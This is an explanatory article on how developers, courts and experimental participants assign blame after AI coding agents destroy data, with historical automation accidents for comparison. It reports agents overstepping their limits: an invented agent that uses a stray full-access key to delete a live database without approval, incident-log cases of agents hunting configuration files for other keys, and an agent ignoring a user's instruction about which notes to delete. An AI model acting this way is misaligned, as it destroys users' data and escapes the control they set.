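# How developer communities assign blame after viral AI agent failures

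## What an AI agent failure is, and what blaming someone for it involves

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions on a computer (commands, file edits, calls to online services) to carry out a task a person has set. Sometimes those actions destroy things the person wanted to keep, such as databases, source code and home directories. Since July 2025, a number of these failures have become viral incidents, meaning that accounts of them spread widely on social media, on forums or in the press. One was the deletion of a database at the software firm PocketOS. Developers then argue in public about whether the fault lies with the person who ran the agent, the model, the product around the model, or the service that carried out the deletion.

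### How a coding agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent combines the model with a second program, which developers call a harness, that can carry out actions. When the user types a request, the model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names an action such as running a command or opening a file. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next tool call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. It may run dozens of commands in response to a one-line request.

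An agent gets its access from its user. Claude Code runs in the user's own terminal, so it can run any command the user could. It can also use access keys, which online services accept in place of a password, if it finds them in files it can read. Approval settings determine which actions must wait for a person to agree. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide for its agent Codex, distinguishes between what the agent is technically able to do, which a sandbox (a restricted part of the computer) limits, and when it must stop and ask. In mid-2026, Codex could by default write only inside the project folder and had no network access. Claude Code now usually starts in a mode where an automatic classifier blocks risky actions without asking the user. It also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but it takes no snapshots of remote databases.

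Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent with access to a developer's whole account breaks this rule from the start, because the account can do far more than any single task requires.

An agent can be limited by hard controls or soft instructions, and much of the later argument comes from people confusing the two. A hard control is a limit that software enforces, such as a blocked command or a restricted access key. A soft instruction is a written limit that the model reads and may or may not follow. Anthropic tells users that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change its permissions. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents.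 In five of them, the user had relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it. One of these users had told Google's Gemini CLI to delete only old, unused notes and to show them first, but it deleted thousands of current ones.

Hard controls can fail too. A rule that blocks a delete command matches the text of the command, so it can miss the same program when the command is worded differently. In three of Yan's 30 episodes, a hard control failed; in one of these, Gemini CLI listed 14 blocking rules as active and then did not apply them. In 17 others, the control worked as its makers built it, but the user could not see what it covered. Yan chose cases for their detail, so these counts don't show how common each kind of failure is.

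### Six links in a chain

In an invented case, a small firm runs an appointment-booking site and keeps two databases with a hosting service: "bookings", which is live, and "bookings-2", a test copy left over from the spring. Dana, a developer, tells her agent to "clean up the old database", meaning the test copy. The agent assumes she means "bookings" because it has the earlier creation date. Its own login cannot delete databases, so it searches the disk and finds a key with full control of the firm's account, which a colleague saved in a settings file for another job. Dana has switched off the approval prompts and is in a meeting, so the agent sends the delete command without her approval. The service deletes the database immediately, with no second confirmation, and deletes the backups too because it stores them alongside the database.

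| Link | What would have broken the chain |
| --- | --- |
| A vague request | Dana names the database she wants gone. |
| A wrong guess by the model | The agent picks the test copy, or asks which one she means. |
| A key on the disk | With only its own login, the agent gets an error and stops. |
| A service that deletes at once | The service offers soft delete, a deletion that the customer can undo for a set time, and Dana undoes it. |
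| Backups in the same place | The firm restores last night's copy and re-enters a morning's bookings. |
| A user who was not watching | Dana reads the name in the command and refuses it. |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of agent failures during routine tasks, adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and it issued a command to delete the shared copies on the server. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys.

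The last row of the table needs a caveat because a user can be present and still miss the command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants in a coding session where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a product change, and the participants were not protecting their own data. Even so, watching the agent probably protects users less than "she should have been watching" implies.

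The firm would have kept its data if any one link in the chain had been missing, so each link is what lawyers call a "but-for" cause. The six causes are spread over several parties, and nothing in the chain ranks them. Even the first two are hard to tell apart. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions between developers and agents, has one label for a request that left room for interpretation and another for an agent that misread what the developer wanted, but both definitions describe an agent filling a gap wrongly.

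*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) identifies the decisive step as the earliest point at which the error entered the run, or at which someone whose job was to stop the error permanently lost the chance. The rule works only if somebody has first settled who had which job. The work argues that being able to catch an error does not make a checker responsible for it if the checker never had that task.

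### Cause, blame, responsibility, liability

People in these arguments conflate several terms, including cause and blame. A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) defines blame as responding in a particular way to something of negative significance about a person or their behaviour. *A Theory of Blame*, by the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), adds that blame needs a warrant. People can be angry at the weather, or at a person without knowing why, but someone who says "he deserves blame" has to give the listener reasons.

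Malle and his co-authors leave the word "responsibility" out of their theory as "hopelessly equivocal", because researchers have used it to mean cause, intention, duty and blame itself. The word is clearest when it means having the job of preventing or repairing something, and whoever has that job may not be the one who did the thing. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment system and a developer approves the change after a careless look. The model produced the faulty expression, but the developer's review, the release process and the organisation running the service still need examining.

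Legal liability determines who has to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that under American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, an AI system is not a legal person. It cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone, so a human or a company must bear its share of the fault. The amount owed depends on rules that have little to do with anyone's moral sense. A victim who bears 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000 under one doctrine and nothing under another. An employer can owe the full cost of an employee's mistake without having done anything blameworthy.

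### The path model of blame

Malle and his co-authors call their account the path model because a person working out whom to blame follows a path of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did some person or group cause it? If not, there may be anger or sadness but there is nobody to blame.
3. Did they do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were their reasons? A good reason lowers the blame and a selfish one raises it.
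5. If not, should they have prevented it (duty), and could they have (capacity)? Capacity includes both foreseeing the harm and having the means to stop it. Blame for an accident requires duty and capacity together.

In their experiments, participants who read about a bad event and could ask anything mostly asked questions in this order. The psychologists acknowledge that direct evidence on duty is sparse, since most studies use stories in which the duty is obvious. Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence. They had mock jurors divide the fault for AI accidents, including a case of data loss, among the victim, the user and the company deploying the AI. They then compared parties whom a juror judged to have caused the harm unintentionally. The party with more of the two factors, duty and capacity, received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares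 had been random. But two parties with identical answers received similar shares only 37% of the time. The path seems to predict who gets more blame much better than how much they get.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of influence between causal judgment and blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, argues that each affects the other as people imagine how events could have gone otherwise. The three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* are consistent with this. Participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant people who acted identically, because they could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. Readers can likewise imagine many ways a professional developer could have avoided losing a database.

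In Dana's case the early questions are easy to answer. Losing the live database breaks a norm, several parties helped to cause it, and nobody wanted it. The agent did issue the delete command deliberately, insofar as a program can do anything deliberately, but it had classed the database as a leftover. Blame then depends on each party's duty and capacity to prevent the loss.

Dana had a duty, since she set the task and looks after the firm's data, but it is less clear that she had the capacity to prevent the failure. She could have named the database and left the prompts on, but she did not know about the key, and without it her vague instruction would have produced an error message. Her harshest critics have to believe that a competent developer expects stray keys. She may instead be seen as a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who is blamed for an automation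 failure they could barely control.

The colleague who saved the key, and the firm that never asked where its backups were, look worse on both counts. They had months to act, and a key with narrower permissions takes minutes to make. They are easy to overlook because they did nothing on the day of the failure.

It is harder to decide whether the model can be blamed. Malle and his co-authors restrict blame to parties that can understand and remember norms and adjust their behaviour to them. Readers who think a language model meets that test can blame it for not asking, while those who don't must consider the company that made it instead. That company could have built the agent to stop before any deletion, and it could foresee agents searching for keys, as Anthropic's log shows, but it could not know which of Dana's databases was live. Its duty depends a good deal on what it promised and which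 settings it shipped.

The hosting service had the best last chance to prevent the loss, because delaying the deletion by three days would have saved all the data. But it received a valid key and a clear command, and customers who delete data often want it gone. Two people can therefore agree on everything in the log and still blame different parties, because they disagree about whose job it was to prevent the loss.

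### Three verdicts and two catchphrases

User-blame is the view that the person or firm running the agent is at fault, for example because they granted it access or had no backups. Tool-blame places the fault with the model or the agent product, for example because it ignored an instruction. System-blame places it in how permissions, interfaces, backups and incentives were arranged across several parties. System-blame is hard to reconcile with the path model, in which only a person or group can be a target of blame. Someone who holds it must either name the people who made the arrangement or accept that they are diagnosing the failure rather than blaming anyone for it.

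Developers have slang for blaming the user. "User error" comes from technical support and means that the product worked but the person operated it wrongly. "Skill issue" comes from video games, where it is the stock reply to a player who blames the game for a defeat. It is harsher because it implies that a better developer using the same agent would not have lost a database. Blaming the user is not limited to programmers. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants read scenarios in which AI systems behaved badly, and in every scenario some of them blamed the human in the conversation. The more experienced AI users often blamed poor prompting, while others blamed the programmer.

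### Where developers argue

These developer communities meet on a handful of sites. Hacker News is a link-sharing forum run by the startup investor Y Combinator. Reddit has separate boards, called subreddits, for programming, particular AI products, AI enthusiasts, and AI critics. The first account of an incident can appear on X, sometimes in a post by the person who lost the data. Issue trackers, the public lists of bug reports that software projects keep on sites such as GitHub, contain logs and configuration files. Blogs have room for longer arguments.

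Many readers see only the top of a thread, and on forums, votes largely determine which comments appear there. Hacker News members can upvote stories and comments, established members can also downvote comments, and stories fall in rank as they age. Reddit members can vote either way, and the usual sorting favours comments with a high share of upvotes. X ranks replies partly by how much response they draw. GitHub issues mostly show comments in chronological order, so appearing first there doesn't indicate popularity. Early comments have more time to collect votes, and a one-line verdict is probably easier to vote for than a paragraph on key permissions. The top comment shows what that forum's voters preferred, so it isn't a reliable measure of what developers in general think.

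Everyone in such a thread also knows the outcome. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a paper on blame for robot errors, cites research on hindsight bias showing that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. It also cites evidence that bias enters into blame when people feel less pressure to justify it, as they do when judging members of an out-group. A developer who ran an agent on live data may be an outsider on a forum for AI sceptics but a regular on one for the agent's users.

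## Earlier disputes over who was to blame when automation failed

People argued about whether to blame the operator or the machine long before coding agents existed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined several of these disputes and repeatedly found that automation spread control of a task across designers, managers, software and an operator, while most of the responsibility stayed with the operator. She called this a moral crumple zone because the human absorbs the blame and the technology looks faultless, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can happen without anyone intending it.

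### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe. They accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's main cooling loop. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started automatically, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Water couldn't flow through the backup pipes either, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position.

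The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water either. They had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

On 11 April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened with operators turning a minor accident into a major one and mentioned the plant's confusing design only at the end. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems at the plant and called for more attention to how people and instruments work together. Yet it also wrote, near the start of its report, that the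 accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the popular story left out nearly everyone else. The filters had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves and document the tests in ways that cut corners to save time and money.

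### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In an A330 the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and normally overrides any input that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. On this flight ice blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so the pilots suddenly had control, without the stall protection.

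One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The other tried to correct him, but neither could feel what the other was doing with his stick, so one pushed while the other pulled. The stall warning made matters worse. Once the wing's angle reached about 41 degrees (3 would have been normal), the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

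French investigators attributed the accident to the aircraft's feedback to the crew, the pilots' training and the pilots' responses. American coverage concentrated on the pilots. CNN led with their failure to understand what was happening, and mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

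Elish contrasts this coverage with how people talked about the technology when it was new. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an expert who said the computers on an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish agrees that autopilots have made flying much safer, and her argument is about the rules around them. American regulations make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, and regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, an autopilot that hands over in time has not malfunctioned, however badly it has prepared the pilot, so only the pilot is left to blame.

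The French courts took seventeen years over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and contradicted one another. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, an appeal chamber revived it in 2021, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023, according to the timeline from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court had found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

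The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) gives the judges' reasons as a list of each company's faults. Airbus had underrated the danger of the sensor failures and delayed telling airlines what it knew. It had also not programmed the cockpit display to explain the failure in its first seconds. Air France had not trained its crews for this situation, although some of them had encountered and reported the same icing in 2008 and 2009. The judges rejected the defence argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

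The ruling held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). This goes well beyond rejecting the defence argument. But the pilots were dead and only the companies were on trial, so "solely" may carry less weight than it would if a surviving pilot had also been a defendant. The French pilots' union SNPL, a party to the case, welcomed the decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as proof that the accident was more than an isolated human error. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus said that the judgment contradicts the earlier decisions and that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation.

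The conviction fits Elish's reading of the crash. The press blamed the operators in 2012, but the blame did not stay with them, at least in court.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The first headlines were about a self-driving car that had killed someone. The coverage turned to Vasquez after footage showed her glancing down at her lap just before the impact. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

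Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. If it had been on, the Volvo would probably have stopped in time.

The NTSB nevertheless found that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Its investigators concluded that she had been watching television on her phone, according to Riess and Sottile's *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*. She had denied using the phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge gave her three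 years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family and taken more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. The article also raises the question of whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded instantly.

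Vasquez is harder to excuse than the Air France pilots, who were at least trying to fly the plane. In the terms of the path model, she had a duty to watch the road and, if the investigators were right about the phone, could easily have watched it more. But her job was badly suited to a human, because she had to sit in a car that mostly drove itself and react at once on the rare occasion when it didn't. Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme because it could not solve this handoff problem. What Vasquez was watching also has no bearing on whether Uber was right to run the car without the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

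### A counterexample, and the limits of the cases

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed a series of commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose and then displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, so the technician delivered another. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in its headline.

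Elish gives three reasons for the difference. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' pain. And the machine had plainly not worked as designed, whereas she thinks the automation at Three Mile Island and on flight 447 largely did.

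These are sensible conjectures, but they come from comparing a handful of accidents that she chose to illustrate an idea. She says that moral crumple zones are not a property of every automated system, and that she is writing mostly about American perceptions. She cites historical work in which "pilot error" keeps turning up as a catch-all explanation for air accidents, but she has no count of who was blamed across automation accidents in general. Her cases can therefore show that operators sometimes take too much of the blame, but not how often.

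### Software's blameless postmortems

Some software companies have tried to review failures without blaming anyone. John Allspaw, who then worked at the online marketplace Etsy, described its approach in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who had contributed to an outage wrote down what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. The company promised not to punish them for what they reported.

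Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects punishment will leave out the details that explain the failure. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and somebody else makes the same mistake later. He also thinks an investigation should start with "human error" and ask why the engineer's action made sense at the time, since the engineer wouldn't have taken it otherwise. Asked whether this lets people off the hook, he answers no, and then "Well, maybe". They escape punishment, but they have to help prevent the failure from happening again.

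GitLab, a company that hosts code for developers, put this into practice in front of a large audience in 2017. On 31 January, its live database stopped copying data to a standby server under heavy load, partly from spam. The engineer trying to fix it had meant to stop for the night, since it was about 23:00 his time, and GitLab (2017) recorded in its first note on the incident that frustration was setting in. He decided to clear the standby's data folder but ran the command on the live server by mistake. He stopped it after a second or two, but only 4.5 GB of around 300 GB was left.

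GitLab had five methods of backing up or copying its data, and none of them was working reliably. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traced the reasons by repeatedly asking why. The daily backups had failed because they ran the wrong version of a program. Nobody knew, because the mail system had rejected the emails reporting the errors. Nobody had tested the backups, because no one had been made responsible for doing so. GitLab recovered most of its data from a snapshot that the same engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for other work. It lost the changes made after the snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

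The technology site The Register, in *GitLab.com melts down after wrong directory deleted, backups fail*, called the engineer "a tired sysadmin" but mocked the company, whose restore tools had failed five times out of five. InfoQ blamed three causes in its headline, *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017). Other developers sent sympathy under the hashtag #HugOps, and a group from Google brought the engineers $300 to cheer themselves up. GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) announced that the engineer would still get the promotion he had been about to receive. GitLab chose which messages to reprint there, so they don't show what developers in general thought.

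GitLab had published its working notes during the recovery and streamed the work live. In an interview, Increment's *The benefits of transparency*, its chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, attributed developers' sympathy to this openness, which let them see why the failure had happened. The engineer had put his own name in the notes and argued for keeping it there when Sijbrandij suggested removing it.

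Afterwards GitLab took snapshots every hour instead of every day. It also planned to test its backups automatically, make command prompts show more clearly which server an engineer is on, and appoint an owner for data safety. It chose not to concentrate on blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command would have prevented this accident but not data loss from a corrupted disk or the many other possible causes.

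On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers from S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. The engineer was following an established procedure but entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended. Two essential parts of S3 had to restart completely, and the service took more than four hours to recover. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update its public status page because the page's controls depended on S3.

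"A typo will do the trick," wrote King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, an article in Fortune. In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017), Amazon's cloud division acknowledged the mistyped input, did not name the engineer, and put the weight on the tool, which had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum capacity, which is a hard control. (In 2026 Amazon's statement about an outage involving its coding agent Kiro put the fault on the user.)

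Both accounts come from the companies themselves. A company that had fired its engineer would have had little reason to publish a postmortem like these, so they probably make the industry look kinder than it is. They are better evidence of how the companies fixed the problems. Neither company relied on telling its engineers to be more careful, and both found weaknesses that had existed long before the mistakes.

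### Pilots, airlines and people who run agents

Someone supervising a coding agent is in some ways like the pilots of flight 447. The agent works fast, and the user can't see why the model picked one database over another. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Elish cites research in which pilots' awareness generally fell as automation increased. Anthropic's experiment, in which most participants let a dangerous command through, suggests that something similar happens to people supervising agents. The user probably should have read the prompt, just as the pilot should have lowered the nose, but pointing this out isn't very useful in either case.

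But the pilots didn't choose the sensors or write their own training programme. Many agent users picked the agent, decided which keys it could reach and turned off the approval prompts. They could also have kept a backup elsewhere. They made these decisions in advance, with time to think and no alarms going off. In aviation, the airline makes these kinds of decisions, and the Paris judges readily blamed the airline. A developer working alone with an agent fills the roles of both pilot and airline.

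The moral crumple zone therefore describes an operator's position during the failure much better than in the weeks before it. It fairly describes an employee whose firm told her to use an agent and set its permissions for her, if colleagues then blame her for one missed prompt. Applying it to an operator who gave the agent access to the live database and kept the only backups in the same place excuses too much. The concept depends on the operator having had little control, and this operator had plenty until the agent started running.

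What the user could have known matters here too. Dana didn't know about her colleague's key, and in most of Yan's episodes the user couldn't see what a control covered. A developer who trusts a setting that protects less than its name suggests is in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, who were reading the level in the wrong tank.

A user's carelessness doesn't clear the agent's maker, either. The judges faulted Airbus mostly for what it knew and how slowly it passed that on. An agent maker whose own incident log shows agents searching for stray keys has comparable knowledge, and a user's missing backups don't excuse its failure to act on it. The parallel is only moral, since Airbus was convicted under French criminal law and is appealing.

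The sympathy for GitLab's engineer is a weaker precedent than it looks. In 2017, readers could sympathize with a tired engineer and still laugh at his employer's backups. When the founder of a small company posts that an agent has deleted the database, the person readers might sympathize with is also the employer responsible for the backups. Someone who mocks the founder for having none may be applying the same standard that people applied to GitLab.

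Elish's explanation of the Therac-25 case doesn't settle whether people will blame the user or the agent after a viral failure. These incidents become public within hours, before anyone has investigated, which is when Elish says operators tend to be blamed. But people may blame the agent instead, because the user, like the Therac-25 technicians with their misleading display, often learns of a deletion only after it has happened, and because an agent that ignores an instruction looks like a machine that has failed. Experiments such as Avery's with mock juries can vary these conditions one at a time, which is impossible with historical accidents.

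## What experiments show about blaming an AI, its user and its maker

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people assign blame to an AI and its user. British and American participants read a short invented story in which a general-purpose AI breaks into hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. They scored each party from 0 to 100 on how much it was to blame, how much it had caused the losses, and how well it could have foreseen them. The scores didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both parties heavily or neither.

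### How much the user decided

In Study 1, 50 participants read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks the AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out on its own that hacking a bank is the best way. Participants blamed the AI more than Brown (78.4 against 45) and thought it had been better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). When they explained their scores, they mostly mentioned what each party had intended or could foresee (26% of responses), autonomy (20%), or one party breaking a moral or legal norm (18%).

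Study 2 gave about 160 people one of three versions of the story. One version repeated the vague request from Study 1 and got a similar result, with blame ratings of 73.7 for the AI and 49.7 for Brown. In another, Brown asks for nothing and only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself that money would increase its influence. The ratings were almost the same as with the vague request, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Brown. In the remaining version, Brown sets both the goal and the means by telling the AI to make money by hacking the bank. The blame then reversed, with 86.7 for Brown and 47.4 for the AI.

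Oddly, Brown received an average blame score of 49 for mentioning his plans to a chatbot. Part of the explanation is that participants disagreed widely. The standard deviation was about 35 points, larger than if they had picked numbers at random from the scale. Many must have thought he had done almost nothing wrong, and many others that he was heavily to blame. So programmers aren't the only people who disagree about whether to blame the user or the tool.

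The wording of the stories probably widened the gap between the scores. The version with the explicit order describes Brown as "a malicious user" who wants the theft to happen, unlike anyone who loses a database by accident. The version with the vague request states that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". A developer posting about a lost database may claim the same, but readers can doubt it.

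### The same act by a person and by an AI

Study 3 suggests that people hold machines to a more lenient standard than humans, the opposite of what one might conclude from Study 1. A further 160 people read stories with the roles swapped, so that the AI gave Brown the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Carro and Lagnado then compared the scores with those from Study 2.

| What the party did | Average blame if human | Average blame if AI |
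| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked the other party to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank, and did so | 94 | 74 |
| Ordered the other party to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on the other party's orders | 87 | 47 |

Participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI for doing the same thing. The gap was widest when the human or AI was following orders. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains this, since a person can refuse an order to rob a bank, whereas people may assume that an AI simply does what its user says. On this reading, the AI in Study 1 got most of the blame because it had made the criminal decision, and a human who made the same decision would have got even more.

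The swapped stories, though, ask the reader to imagine an AI that wants to fund its own political campaign, so the low scores for the AI may partly reflect people not taking the stories seriously.

### Adding the maker, and splitting the AI in two

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version with the vague request, the company has skipped security tests that could have anticipated the failure. Brown leaves the AI running while he goes grocery shopping, although the company says that users should watch it continuously. The 78 participants who read this version rated the company's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and Brown's at 36.4. Brown's rating was lower than the 49.7 he received in the story without the company, even though he behaved worse in this one.

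Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party reduces the blame placed on other humans but not on the AI. The evidence for this is weak. The drop in Brown's blame was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), the AI's score also fell slightly, and they found no significant difference between the two drops.

In the other version, Brown orders the hack, and the company has released the AI despite learning in tests that it could suggest ways of attacking banks. The 81 readers of this version gave Brown 87.5, the company 77.8 and the AI 49.2. They treated a company that ignored its test results much like one that hadn't done enough testing. But the company did something wrong in both versions, so the study doesn't show how people would treat a maker that had tested its product properly.

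Study 5 left the company out and described the AI as two components, a language model that plans the steps and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. This roughly matches the division between model and harness in a coding agent. After a vague request, the 80 participants in this condition rated blame at 79.3 for the tool, 69.9 for the model and 28.2 for Brown, the user. Describing the AI as two things instead of one lowered the user's blame by 21 points, and this time the user's score fell significantly more than the AI's. The description made no real difference when Brown had ordered the hack.

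Developers would probably rank the two components in the opposite order, because the model chooses the commands. The story's statement that the tool acted "autonomously" may have misled participants. The drop in Brown's score is the more useful result for agent incidents, where one company often makes the model and another the product. A commenter who points out this division gives readers two companies to blame, and they may then blame the user less.

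### Who inherits the AI's share

Jurors in a real trial can't assign fault to an AI, so Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors would reassign that fault. They had 199 American mock jurors, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each read two of four stories in which someone loses $100,000 after a person uses a generative AI. The jurors first split 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and had them split the fault again among the other three.

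In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two stories. Jurors also said how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. Their answers had almost no correlation with the fault they gave the AI (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feeling), so thinking of AI as a person didn't seem to be why they blamed it.

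Someone who holds a company responsible for whatever its AI does would assign all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. Three jurors who started with the same figures show what people did in practice.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
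| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A made the company absorb everything. Juror B removed the AI and scaled up the other shares in proportion, so the company's 40 of the remaining 85 parts became 47%. Juror C shifted fault to the victim and the user, leaving the company with less than it had before anyone mentioned the law.

Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the completed verdicts. In 71 of these (73%), the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the company had absorbed the AI's whole share. That figure includes people like Juror B, who kept the balance between the remaining parties the same. In 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), the user or the victim received more fault than proportional scaling would have given them. The extra fault went to the user alone in 13 verdicts, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3. The 27% figure is better evidence that some people actively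 move an AI's fault onto whoever was near it. Even that may be too high, because some jurors may simply have changed their minds, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI left in to show how often that happens.

Nguyen and colleagues' data-loss case most resembles a viral agent incident among the stories in these experiments. A shop owner shares a web server with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The shop owner manages the server and has ignored two emails from the provider recommending its free backups. The neighbour gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds that the server is full and assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter. It deletes those orders, most of which belong to the shop, without asking.

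In the second round, jurors assigned an average of 41% of the fault to the shop owner, who had never used the agent. One juror gave him 50% because he "ignored two emails recommending backups and labels, and left the data unprotected". Another juror had given the AI 65% in the first round because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

The researchers wrote the story so that the victim would deserve about half the fault, and had jurors read a statement that he could have made backups, so the 41% doesn't tell us how much blame people would normally assign. But it shows that lay people will put a large share on the person who neglected the backups, even when somebody else ran the agent.

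### The person who could have stepped in

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery looked at cases in which the machine acts first and then hands control to a person. Thirty Americans each read 16 reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average rating was 12.5.

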